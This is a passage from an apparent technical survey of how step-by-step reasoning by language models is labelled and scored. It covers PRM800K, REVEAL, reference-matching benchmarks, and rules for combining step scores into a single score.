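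Finding the first error in a solution is difficult. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They chose the same step as the first error only 43% of the time, and chose steps at most one apart 64% of the time.

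Yeadon and colleagues disagreed most about how to treat exploration, where a solver tries an approach and drops it. They decided that exploration is not itself an error, but a false claim made while exploring is. A solver may apply conservation of energy correctly, find that it does not help, and move on without penalty. If the solver applies it incorrectly, that step counts as the first error even if the solver later abandons the approach.

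### PRM800K: one label per step, up to the first mistake

PRM800K is a large example of how these choices work together. Its solutions answer about 12,000 MATH problems, and all of them come from a single model that Lightman and colleagues built from OpenAI's GPT-4.

Their detailed definitions combine several of the six properties. A step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to check. It is positive if it also makes progress toward the solution. Every other step is negative, so a negative label can mean that a step is false, unreasonable or just hard to check. The neutral label also covers ambiguous steps, which let the researchers decide later how to count them.

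In one solution from the released data, the model has to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The first line of the solution restates the goal, and the labeller marked it neutral. In the third line, the model writes 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000, and the labeller marked this line negative. The other 13 lines have no labels. They include a correct count of the factors of 2 in 20! and a final multiplication that is correct but uses the wrong power of 2.

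Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for labelling steps only up to the first mistake. It simplified the comparison between step labels and labels on whole solutions, because for a wrong solution the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. It also kept the labellers' work similar for both kinds of label, because judging a whole solution without an answer key already means looking for a first mistake.

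The researchers first tried another method, which produced about 5% of the labels. Labellers rated several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many of the alternatives were repetitive, and some solutions contained one reasonable remark after another but made little progress. For the remaining 95%, the model wrote complete solutions in advance. This phase ran in ten rounds, and between rounds the researchers retrained the scoring model they used to pick out convincing wrong solutions.

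Only 13.2% of the solutions in this later phase ended correctly, yet 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. The labels leave out everything after a solution's first mistake, so the 74.1% does not describe complete solutions.

Labellers could see the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. Lightman and colleagues withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing labellers toward one method. To qualify for the main phase, labellers had to work through 30 test problems and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers also mixed test problems into the regular work to catch labellers whose quality had slipped. The full collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing the quality checks and unfinished work leaves the usually cited figures of about 800,000 labels on about 75,000 solutions.

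### REVEAL: separate labels for facts and logic

REVEAL, a dataset by Jacovi and colleagues, separates judgments that PRM800K combines. It contains three language models' answers to questions from four earlier datasets. The questions cover general knowledge, pairs of linked facts, sports and numerical estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Each sentence of an answer counts as a step.

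Thirteen annotators judged the items, and each item received five judgments. Jacovi and colleagues made checking facts and checking logic separate tasks because they thought that doing both at the same time would cause interference between them.

In the logic task, annotators read the whole answer and decided three things about each step:

1. They judged whether it was relevant to the question. An irrelevant step does not make the answer wrong.
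2. They chose its type. An attribution step brings in outside information, a logic step draws an inference from the question or earlier steps, and some steps do both.
3. If the step drew an inference, they judged whether the inference was correct, on the assumption that all the stated facts were true.

Under that assumption, the conclusion that Texas has more people than California counts as correct. Once an answer contains an incorrect inference, the correctness of later inferences is undefined.

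In the support task, annotators compared each attribution step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. They marked each paragraph as fully supporting, partly supporting, contradicting or not supporting the step, and stopped once they found full support or a contradiction. If the step also drew an inference, they assumed the inference was correct. In both tasks, they explained every judgment in writing.

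Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for attribution steps and 0.46 for logic steps. Alpha is another scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18% of answers that had at least one step on which no label got three of the five votes. The other 1,002 answers, with 3,360 steps, form the main dataset.

The researchers then studied the disputed steps, some of which had more than one difficulty. Among 52 logic steps:

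- 42% contained a calculation or unit conversion that was difficult to verify;
- 31% had an unclear reference or standard;
- 29% came after an invalid inference, which annotators may have found hard to ignore;
- 23% involved a dispute about relevance.

In 26% of the 199 disputed attribution steps, the most common difficulty, some annotators used general knowledge that others did not. Another 24% involved the boundary between the categories of support. In one case, a step stated that Jonathan Nolan directed *Westworld*, which could also have meant the film, while the paragraph said that he directed the first episode of the television series. In another, a step called Maradona a soccer player, while the paragraph called him a former professional footballer.

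Better instructions might resolve some of these cases, as Jacovi and colleagues suggest. Others arise because ordinary language can reasonably be read in more than one way.

### Traces that correct themselves

The answers in REVEAL's main dataset averaged 3.4 steps, which left little room for a model to notice a mistake and go back. Reasoning traces are much longer, and models often correct themselves in them. Yang and colleagues wrote two rules for steps that come after a mistake:

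- **Error propagation:** a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach.
- **Error cessation:** a step is correct if it fixes the earlier mistake or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

One of their examples is to find which of five runners had the second highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, a speed of 1.6. In step 5, the model divides time by distance and gets 0.625. In step 6, it calculates the speeds of three other runners almost exactly, but ranks Carla second because its figure for Briana is too low. It repeats the ranking in step 7, then rechecks the calculations in step 8 and confirms them. In step 9, it corrects Briana's speed and ranks her second, and it confirms this answer in the last two steps.

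The labels for this trace depend heavily on the convention:

| Convention | Steps 1–4 | Step 5 | Steps 6–8 | Steps 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first mistake, as in PRM800K | Not wrong | Wrong | No label | No label |
| Reject everything after it, as in *AutoPRM* | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Allow for repair, as Yang and colleagues do | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

Only the last convention distinguishes this trace from one that never recovers. The difference matters for automatic graders. Yang and colleagues tested three existing scoring models on solutions with right answers. All three were less accurate on repaired solutions than on error-free ones, and one model's accuracy was 79% on error-free solutions but 27% on repaired ones.

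The new rules still leave some awkward cases. Step 6 gets a single "wrong" label although most of its calculations are sound. The instructions also have a special rule that the last step is correct if and only if its answer matches the answer key. Taken literally, this rule would make the last step of response C correct, even though it rests on two uncorrected mistakes and would be wrong under error propagation.

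Yang and colleagues gave language models these rules and the correct answer, then had them label the steps. People with bachelor's or graduate degrees checked the models' judgments and accepted one only if both the label and the explanation were reasonable. They accepted the judgments of OpenAI's o1 on 96.3% of steps, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 72.6% and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 66.8%. Newer models have since replaced all three. Because the checkers could see the labels and explanations, they may have agreed with the models more often than if they had labelled the steps from scratch.

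The evidence that the extra labels produce a better scoring model is weaker. Yang and colleagues trained one scoring model on all the labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first mistake. Each model then picked one of 64 solutions to each test problem. The first model's picks had the right answer on 79.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 78.0% for the second, and on 23.3% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 20.0%, a difference of one problem. When they trained the second model on more solutions to make up for the missing labels, the two models tied on MATH and the first led by two problems on AIME.

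### What a single label leaves out

REVEAL has separate labels for factual support and logical errors. In its main dataset, 200 of the 1,002 answers had full support for every fact and no logical errors. If each step were labeled only correct or wrong, we would know only that the other 80% contained a wrong step. The separate labels show that 77.3% of all answers had a step without full support, while only 18.5% had a logical error.

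A reasoning step can lack support for more than one reason. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that the retrieved paragraphs did not support and found that 21 were true. In some cases the paragraphs were irrelevant, and in others the annotator needed further knowledge, such as what the abbreviation "ACM" stands for. Labeling these steps "wrong" would group them with false claims and bad inferences, although some of them need a better search for evidence.

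More labels do not always add information. In their pilot, Yeadon and colleagues also asked annotators to rate each solution's coherence and name the type of error. Annotators gave the same coherence rating 92.2% of the time, and two error types accounted for 74.5% of the choices. The researchers dropped both questions from the main study.

A single label per step also doesn't show how the steps depend on one another. If a grader rejects every step that relies on a mistake, response C gets the same four labels as a response with four unrelated mistakes. If the grader marks only steps 1 and 3 wrong, the labels don't show that step 4 reaches 60 because those two mistakes cancel out. To record these dependencies, the grader would have to note which earlier steps each step relies on.

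## Matching a reference solution and being right

A grader with a reference solution does not have to judge each step from scratch. The grader lists the intermediate results in the reference and checks which of them appear in the response. The reference for the tank problem gives the amounts 40, 80, 20 and 60 litres.

| Response | Amounts it shares with the reference | Score | Final answer | Written reasoning |
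|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 80, 20, 60 | 4 of 4 | Right | Sound |
| B | 60 | 1 of 4 | Right | Sound, by another route |
| C | 60 | 1 of 4 | Right | Two errors that cancel out |
| D | 40, 80, 20 | 3 of 4 | Wrong | Sound until the last subtraction |
| E | 60 | 1 of 4 | Right | None to judge |

D has the only wrong answer, yet it scores higher than B, which is entirely correct. B gets the same score as C and E. Reasoning can therefore be sound without matching the reference.

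Matching the reference solution isn't sufficient for being right either. Suppose a sixth response says that half of 120 is 40, which leaves 80, and that half of 80 is 20, which leaves 60. It would score 4 of 4, although both statements about halves are false.

### Valid routes that score badly

In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) built a scoring method of this kind for engineering problems, and have since updated it with models from 2026. They wrote 150 problem templates. Each is a short program that picks realistic numbers, writes the question, and computes the answer along with every intermediate quantity, which they call a milestone.

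A program searches the response for each milestone's value, allowing a difference of 0.5% and a change of units. It ignores the value's label and position. A language model then classifies each milestone the program could not find as reached in another form, not needed because the response took a different valid route, or missed. Only milestones that the response reached earn credit.

One correct solution scored 1/3 because its route bypassed two of its three milestones. When engineers reviewed a sample of milestones ruled "missing", they concluded in a third of their readings that the response's route did not need the milestone.

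Giving credit for "not needed" would have caused the opposite problem. In a separate validation study, the language model labeled about a quarter of 88 values that the responses had not stated as "not needed".

How milestones are scored can affect comparisons between models. With automatic matching alone, the difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was significant. It was no longer significant after Gull and colleagues left out the milestones that a response's route did not need. They conclude that the models differ in how closely they follow the reference, not in whether they reach the quantities their own routes require.

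Another remedy is to supply several references. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) presents 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems with diagrams, and it compares each response with every available reference and keeps the best score. One problem asks for the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. One reference calculates each mass's contribution separately, while the other uses an inertia tensor, a table of numbers that describes how the mass is spread around the point. Two models answered correctly, and each was closer to a different reference. They scored 0.65 and 0.70 out of 1, so both correct solutions lost about a third of the marks even when compared with the closer reference. Only 72 of the problems have a second reference, so about three quarters are still graded against a single solution.

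The references in this benchmark also include drawings, and a model that writes only text gets no credit for those steps. The steps in right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which writes only text, averaged 42.9 out of 100, while those in wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which can draw, averaged 64.7. Within each model, right answers scored higher than wrong ones, so the measure reflects quality to some extent. But across models, scores depend heavily on the form of the solution, so the gap between these two does not show a gap in reasoning.

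### Wrong answers that score well

The four lowest-scoring models in *EngTrace* stated 46% to 59% of the milestones when their final answers were wrong. Coincidental matches would account for at most 17.5%. One model stated every milestone in about a quarter of its wrong answers.

Partial credit for such a response is reasonable because much of its work is correct. The problem arises when a grader takes its overlap with the reference solution as evidence that it is right. In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their benchmark contains 449 problems from university courses, with the instructors' solutions. They had a language model judge Gemini 3 Flash's responses to the 305 text-only problems and compared its verdicts with those of human experts.

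The judge accepted an average of 20.5 wrong responses when it compared the whole response with the whole reference solution, and 1.25 when it first extracted the requested values and compared only those with the answer key. Gao and colleagues suggest that many correct intermediate statements, superficial similarity to the reference and fluent writing can mislead a judge reading the full text.

A solution can also contain a wrong statement even when its numbers match the reference, as in the sixth tank response. Gull and colleagues took 60 clean solutions and altered a rule, formula or criterion in each without changing any digits. None of their automatic checks flagged the changes. When four language models judged the altered steps, each labelled at most about a third of them as errors.

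### When matching is fair

Matching is defensible when every correct solution must include the same intermediate result, most clearly when the question asks for that result. If the tank problem also asked how much water was left after the first removal, any complete answer would have to include 80. The problem doesn't ask this, and B doesn't need that number to reach the answer.

Matching also works better when the grader accepts equivalents. Some are easy to recognise, such as the same length in metres and millimetres, but others take judgment. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) tests a system that turns questions into database queries. When asked which states have bridges older than the national average, the system returned an extra column of state codes. Its answer failed a strict comparison with the reference output, and the researchers used a further judging step to recover it.

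A grader may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar step is equivalent to anything in the reference. *MMReason* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,384 questions with images, gives such steps half a point. GPT-4o divides each response into steps and uses the reference to mark each one correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Yao and colleagues included the unverifiable category because some problems have several valid solutions.

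This scores response B more leniently, but it makes the totals hard to interpret. A response in which the grader could not verify any step would score 50%. The best model they tested, also GPT-4o, averaged 42.1% on steps and got 25.7% of the final answers right. The gap does not show that GPT-4o reasoned well and then slipped at the end, because half points can raise the step score. The two figures also may not cover the same problems, since the researchers wrote reference steps for only some of the questions.

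### Finding where a solution fails

Unlike an answer key, reference steps can help locate a failure. The first three amounts in Response D match the reference, so its mistake is in the last subtraction.

In *EngTrace*, 63% to 78% of the wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models had at least one missing milestone, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. In most of its wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 5 reached all the intermediate quantities but not the final one. Two models that get the same problem wrong may therefore need different improvements.

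*Omanic*, by Gu and colleagues, is a benchmark of four-part questions. One of them asks which political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose a committee of three from seven people. The answers to the four parts are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

Gu and colleagues grouped the full questions by how many of the four parts a model got wrong when it answered them separately. Two patterns emerged, both averaged across models:

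- **A knowledge floor.** Even when models answered all four parts correctly, they got only about 60% of the full questions right without writing out their reasoning. Writing it out added 21.9 points. When models got three parts wrong, writing out the reasoning made almost no difference (−0.7 points). Written steps helped models combine facts they had, but did not replace facts they lacked.
- **Error propagation.** Without written reasoning, models got the fourth part wrong 33.0% of the time when they had to build on their own earlier answers. The rate was 4.7 points lower when the researchers supplied the correct ones.

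The second pattern is easy to overstate. Models got the fourth part wrong about 28% of the time even when all their earlier answers were correct. Most errors on this last part started there, and mistakes carried over from earlier parts added a few more.

Games can give graders more definite answers to check intermediate conclusions against. In *TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a player must find a three-digit code. Four to six "verifiers" each check a proposed code against one hidden rule and report only pass or fail. For example, one verifier compares the second and third digits, and its rule might be that they are equal. The researchers know every rule, so in the standard version of the game they can check what a player concludes about a verifier, whatever order the player worked in.

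Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract these conclusions from the models' written reasoning and then to judge each one as correct, incorrect, or broad enough to include the right rule without settling on it. They checked 120 outputs by hand. Gemini had missed 13.7% of the conclusions, but 99.7% of those it reported were extracted accurately, and its judgments were 99.4% accurate.

The missed conclusions matter for one of the study's main findings, that models seldom recover from a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 failed to correct 93% of its first mistakes about a rule. But in 86% of cases the extraction recorded no later conclusion about that rule. The model may have kept the mistaken conclusion, changed it without writing so, or written a correction that the extraction missed.

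A player can also win soundly without identifying every rule. A code that passes all the verifiers must be right, and the game's instructions allow players to submit on that basis. OpenAI's o4-mini won 32% of the games in which it left a mistake about a rule uncorrected, compared with 88% of the games in which it made no such mistake or fixed it. Some of the wins with uncorrected mistakes may have been luck, but others could have come from testing the code properly. A grader can use the hidden rules to check whether a stated conclusion is true, but not whether the player needed it to win.

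### Good steps and failed solutions

Gao and colleagues used the instructors' solutions to study why models fail on long problems. A language model divided each solution into short sub-questions with checkable answers, and people reviewed the result. One problem concerns the current through a short circuit between two electrodes. Its solution was divided into eleven sub-questions, beginning with an expression for the current density and ending with the current, which is zero.

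The researchers took problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed and asked it the sub-questions one at a time, including the earlier sub-questions and their answers each time. On the text-only problems, it typically answered 80% to 90% of the sub-questions correctly. They concluded that the model can usually carry out a specified step, but has trouble deriving correct intermediate results and keeping them correct throughout a solution.

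The step accuracy alone doesn't establish a separate weakness in combining steps, though models may have one. If each of eleven steps had an independent 85% chance of being right, all eleven would be right only 17% of the time (0.85¹¹ ≈ 0.17), so ordinary mistakes in individual steps would be enough to make most long solutions wrong.

The model's solutions were also longer than the instructors', averaging 12.20 steps against 10.73 on text-only problems and 13.86 against 11.72 on problems with images. Gao and colleagues see this as inefficiency that creates more chances for error. However, their figures imply that on problems with images, the model used about two extra steps whether or not it solved the problem. On text-only problems, it used about 1.3 extra steps when it succeeded and 1.7 when it failed. The extra steps may reflect fuller explanations as much as a tendency to go wrong.

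### What a sub-question gives away

A tester who asks a sub-question also tells the model how to divide the problem. In the tank example, response C takes 25% of the original 120 litres instead of 25% of what remains. If a tester asks the same model, "What is 25% of the 80 litres that are left?", it will probably answer 20. That would show it can calculate a percentage, but the tester has already corrected the mistake in response C by specifying the 80 litres.

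Models sometimes skip steps they could take. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes a task that requires checking whether a string of 0s and 1s contains more 1s than 0s. Models sometimes tried to state the number of 1s in a single step and failed. GPT-5.2 probably counts them reliably when it reasons at length before answering, so the failure doesn't show that it can't count.

Giving a model a plan of sub-questions can help or hurt. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a model that invented a date when asked directly but found the right answer when given the sub-questions. In another case, the model answered the full question correctly but then failed to recover the facts needed for the sub-questions. The researchers suspect it used a shortcut. Either way, its result on the sub-questions was poor evidence of how it had reached the answer.

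To separate finding a plan from carrying it out, researchers would have to give a model the same problems under several conditions, with repeated attempts at each:

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The problem |
| Own plan | The problem and an instruction to write its own sub-questions |
| Supplied plan | The problem and the reference sub-questions, without answers |
| Supplied plan and results | The problem and the reference sub-questions, with answers up to a chosen point |

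If accuracy rises when the model receives the sub-questions without answers, the model probably lacked a good plan. If accuracy rises again when it also receives the intermediate answers, it had trouble working them out.

*Rethinking Decomposition* provides evidence on the "own plan" condition. The system wrote 258 sub-questions for 82 database questions, and human reviewers judged 96.9% of the sub-questions valid. Bad plans were therefore not the main cause of its errors, which could also arise when it wrote or combined the intermediate queries. But the researchers required it to divide each question, so the result doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

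Gao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash consistently did better when given the sub-questions and their answers than when given the sub-questions alone. Giving it just one sub-question with its answer helped almost as much as giving it a long series of sub-questions without answers. This supports their view that a missing plan was not the main obstacle.

Their experiment did not have the model retry the same problems without help. They had selected problems that the model failed, and it might have solved some on a second try. The nearest thing to a baseline is the condition with one unanswered sub-question, where accuracy stayed low.

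Some intermediate answers also reveal the final answer. In the electrode problem, the tenth of the eleven answers states that the current is zero. This can't easily explain the whole benefit, though, because the gap between the two conditions was largest in the middle of the solutions, where an intermediate answer is less likely to reveal the final one.

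## How step judgments become a score

Response D to the tank problem has three valid steps but the wrong answer, while Response C has two mistakes but the right answer. Which one scores higher depends on the rule that combines step judgments into a single number.

### Six rules and what they measure

Suppose a solution has n steps. A grader gives each step either a label v, which is 1 if the step is valid and 0 if it is wrong, or a score p between 0 and 1. Let f be the number of the first wrong step, or n + 1 if no step is wrong.

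| Rule | Formula | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| All steps valid | 1 if every v is 1, otherwise 0 | The whole solution is sound |
| Share of valid steps | (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n | Individual steps are usually right |
| Progress before the first error | (f − 1) / n | The model gets this far before going wrong |
| Lowest step score | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | Even the weakest step is acceptable |
| Product of step scores | p₁ × … × pₙ | Every step is right, with this probability |
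| Marking scheme | Points earned minus deductions | The solution establishes this much of what the problem requires |

This example applies the rules to the tank responses and counts only new mistakes as wrong, so steps 1 and 3 of response C fail. A hypothetical scoring model gives 1 to every valid step, 0.4 to each of C's mistakes and 0.2 to D's more obvious mistake (80 − 20 = 50). The marking scheme gives 1 point for the first removal, 2 for taking a quarter of what is left, and 1 for a right answer that the work supports.

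| Response | All valid | Share valid | Before first error | Lowest | Product | Points (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 75% | 75% | 0.2 | 0.20 | 3 |
| E | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

C and D tie under the first rule. C leads on the lowest step score, and D on the other four. C would also lead if the grader used only the last step's score, or if the marking scheme gave most of its points for the answer.

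Response E has no steps, so most of the formulas don't apply to it. A program that only looks for a wrong step would find none and pass the response. Another weakness of the share of valid steps is that padding raises it. If D included six more true statements that repeated the question, its share would rise from 75% to 90%.

### What the step scores mean

The right way to combine a model's step scores depends on what those scores estimate. Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, and calculated it by multiplying the step scores. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct.

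Other scoring models estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from the current step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) advises against multiplying these estimates, because they depend on one another. If the chance of success stays at 50% through four steps, the product is about 6%, even though the solution still has a 50% chance of succeeding. The last score is a better summary because it already reflects the earlier steps. In the paper's tests, the last score worked significantly better than the product or the minimum for these models.

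Researchers sometimes choose a scoring rule on principle rather than by results. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the average step score did slightly better than the lowest at selecting solutions, but used the lowest because a single error invalidates a proof. That is reasonable if the score is meant to describe whether a solution is sound, though the average had better results if the aim is only to find right answers.

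### Compounding

The requirement that every step be valid is much harder to meet in long solutions. If each step is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, every step is right in about 67% of 20-step solutions (0.98²⁰) and about 36% of 50-step solutions (0.98⁵⁰).

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to one half. The answer is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the per-step accuracy. This gives about 34 steps when p is 0.98 and 69 when it is 0.99, so halving the per-step error rate roughly doubles the length.

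A grader's mistakes compound too when a proof passes only if every step does. If a grader rejects 2% of valid steps, and each mistake is independent of the others, only 36% of flawless 50-step proofs would pass. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues had a language model divide proofs into steps and accept a proof only if it judged every step correct. The proofs it accepted this way were correct more often than those it accepted when judging each proof as a whole, but it also rejected many more correct proofs.

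In practice, errors at different steps are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. When the researchers put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models that answered without a reasoning trace made more mistakes later, but Qwen3 reasoning models did not.

If errors cluster in this way, average step accuracy is a poor guide to how many solutions are flawless. For example, 100 solutions of 20 steps each, with 40 wrong steps in total, have a step accuracy of 98%. The number of flawless solutions is 60 if every wrong step is in a different solution, but 96 if four solutions contain ten wrong steps each.

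Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, argue that the clustering of mistakes makes pⁿ too optimistic. That doesn't follow from their definition of p, the chance of getting a step right when the model has made no mistake so far. A single mistake already keeps a solution from being flawless, so the mistakes that follow it don't change the chance of a flawless solution.

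The data depart from the formula, though. The tests used tasks of 5 to 50 steps, with 40 trials at each length. In one task, the model had to track rotations, shifts and swaps in a grid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, had a fitted accuracy of 0.929 per step, which predicts success on 48% of 10-step problems and 2.5% of 50-step problems. It actually solved 25% and 10%. This may be because some problems were much easier than others, although the samples are small.

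Steps also differ in difficulty. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that a model's reliability over a long text depends on a few key decisions. They based this argument on other studies and did not test it directly, but arithmetic shows why it would matter for steps. If hard steps are right 95% of the time and routine ones 99.9%, a 50-step solution with 5 hard steps is wholly right about 74% of the time, but a 20-step solution with 10 hard steps only about 59% of the time.

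Comparisons between short and long solutions are therefore easy to get wrong. A model that writes more steps may have attempted harder reasoning, or may have spelled out routine work that another model skipped. Average step accuracy also depends on how the grader divides the text. If 20-step solutions are entirely correct 67% of the time, dividing the same text into 50 steps leaves that figure unchanged but raises average step accuracy from 98% to about 99.2%.

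The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n step scores, reduces the effect of length. If every step scores 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.98 for any number of steps. But it is no longer the probability that the whole solution is right, and it doesn't reflect that a longer solution can have more places to go wrong.

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared the product and the geometric mean on the same step scores. A scoring model from the Qwen family rated 32 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The two rules selected different solutions to 216 of the problems, but final-answer accuracy was almost the same, with 372 problems correct under the product and 369 under the geometric mean.

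Zheng also deleted a step from one solution and added the shortened copy to the candidates. Deleting a step removes a number below 1 from the product, so an incomplete solution can score higher than the complete one. Adding the shortened copy changed the selection more often under the product, by an average of 9.6 percentage points across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, but by only about one or two points for the Qwen model.

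### Points out of seven

Ma and colleagues describe four bands on the 0 to 7 olympiad scale used for ProofBench: 0 for an incorrect proof, 1 to 3 for partial progress, 4 to 6 for a nearly complete proof and 7 for a fully correct one. A proof that consists mostly of true statements can still get 0 if none of them makes real progress, so the score doesn't measure the share of valid steps.

Marking schemes therefore give points for milestones, the results a solution has to establish. Ma and colleagues told the model that wrote their schemes to reserve at least 4 points for the main ideas and at most 3 for routine work. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training a model for olympiad problems, limits a solution to 2 points if it reaches only routine milestones. Otherwise a model could collect points on every problem just by setting it up.

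Deductions are either a fixed loss of 1 or 2 points or a cap on the total. For example, a proof for the 2025 US olympiad problem about a polynomial with a nonreal root might earn 5 points for the first three parts and 1 of the 2 points for the last part, which is flawed. The scheme caps such a proof at 5. If the proof also has a minor gap worth −1, a marker might subtract another point and give it 4. But the instructions for writing schemes allow only the largest deduction, so the score is 5.

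An early flaw can be more serious because later steps may depend on it. Suppose a proof starts from a false lemma and derives the theorem from it in ten valid steps. Ten of the 11 steps are valid (91%), but the theorem remains unproved. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* gives no points for steps that depend on a false or unjustified central claim, but still gives points for valid milestones that don't depend on it. To apply this rule, the marker has to know which steps depend on which.

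Ma and colleagues report a case in which DeepSeek-R1 based an entire proof on the claim that a certain expression is never negative, although it is negative for some values. Their automatic grader treated the error as a missing justification and gave partial credit.

An early mistake that the solver abandons should not lower the score. The grading instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) award all 7 points to a complete and correct proof even if it comes after failed attempts. A rule that scores a solution by its progress before the first error would give that solution a low score.

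An average score doesn't show how many proofs a model completed. A model can average 3.5 points out of 7 by completing half its proofs and getting 0 on the others, or by getting 3 or 4 on every problem and completing none. Mahdavi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in part of their study by counting a ProofBench proof as correct if it scored at least 6. They also used language models to choose among several proofs. The chosen proofs had higher average marks when the models were asked for marks out of 7 than when they were asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect, but they were not consistently more likely to be correct. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that the finer scale mainly helps to find the best of the incorrect proofs.

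### What experts thought of machine-written schemes

Ma and colleagues had two experts rate drafts of the machine-written schemes from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (as good as an expert's). In the second round, both experts gave 35 of 36 schemes a 2 or a 3. They still noted several problems in their comments.

The most important problem was that many schemes gave points for stating a lemma, definition or formula, without requiring a proof or any sign of why it mattered. A model can earn such points by recalling theorems that sound relevant. Ma and colleagues used the experts' comments to revise their instructions. Under the final version, the scheme writer must list arguments that earn nothing, such as conjectures without proof.

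The experts also found that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For one problem from a 2024 competition, the machine-written scheme divided the points among the steps of the official proof, while the competition's own scheme gave points according to the strength of the bound proved. A contestant who proved a weaker bound by another method would get credit under the competition's scheme but might get none under the machine-written one. The experts suggested stating how many points a weaker result earns. *RefGrader* (2025) similarly calls for milestones that any sound solution could reach, with more points for the harder ones.

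The experts also complained that some schemes deducted points for minor calculation errors, although the instructions prohibited it. Many schemes also added up points for small achievements to reach 7, which the experts said did not fit the available contest schemes well. In the one human-written scheme that Ma and colleagues reproduce, several partial credits are not additive, so the points for two modest observations are not added together.

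### ReasoningMath-Plus

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, combine several of these ideas in one formula. Their benchmark, ReasoningMath-Plus, has 150 problems, mostly in algebra and number theory. Each comes with a list of 2 to 10 assertions that the researchers consider necessary for a solution and sufficient to reach the answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares the steps of a response with this list and labels each one 1 or 0. The score, out of 10 and never below 0, is

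10 × (valid steps / N) − length deduction − early-error deduction,

where N is the number of steps in the response.

- **Length deduction:** if the reference has L steps, let r = |N − L| / L. The deduction is 4r·eʳ, multiplied by 1.5 if the response is shorter than the reference, up to a maximum of 3 points.
- **Early-error deduction:** this is 5 points if the first step is wrong. It shrinks as the first error comes later, and disappears after step 25.

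The formula is deterministic, meaning that the same labels always produce the same score, but the labels themselves come from a language model.

With a four-step reference for the tank problem, response A scores 10. Response B has two valid steps, so r is 0.5 and it loses the maximum of 3 points for length, which leaves 7. C gets 5 for its valid steps but loses all 5 for an error in the first step, so it scores 0. D starts with 7.5 and ends with at least 2.5. The formula ranks the sound solutions first, but it penalises B for being concise, and it would also give a flawless six-step solution only 7.

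The 14 models tested, all from 2025, scored at most 5.8 out of 10 on final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the step formula, 4.89. A combined score, weighted 70% on the steps and 30% on the answer, averaged 4.36 and reached at most 5.14. Zheng and colleagues conclude that scores based only on answers can overestimate how robust a model's reasoning is.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The paper's abstract compares the best answer score, 5.8, with the average combined score, 4.36. The step scores are also lower than the answer scores because of how the formula weighs length and early errors. Its deductions removed about 2.7 to 3.2 points from each model's step score. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored roughly 8 on steps, well above the best answer score.

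The formula also affects which responses count as lucky guesses. Zheng and colleagues use that label for the 66 of 996 responses with right answers (6.6%) that scored 3 or less on the steps. But a five-step solution whose only error is in its first step scores 8 − 5 = 3, so some of the 66 may have contained a single early slip that the model later corrected.

The deductions brought the automatic scores slightly closer to human marks. For a scoring model the researchers trained, the correlation rose from 0.604 to 0.633. However, the human markers also had instructions to deduct points for early errors and repetition, so part of that agreement came from the shared criteria.

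### What to report with a step score

A score of "75% on reasoning" could mean that three quarters of the steps were valid, that the average solution was three quarters complete when it first went wrong, or that three quarters of the solutions were flawless. To make a step score interpretable, researchers need to report:

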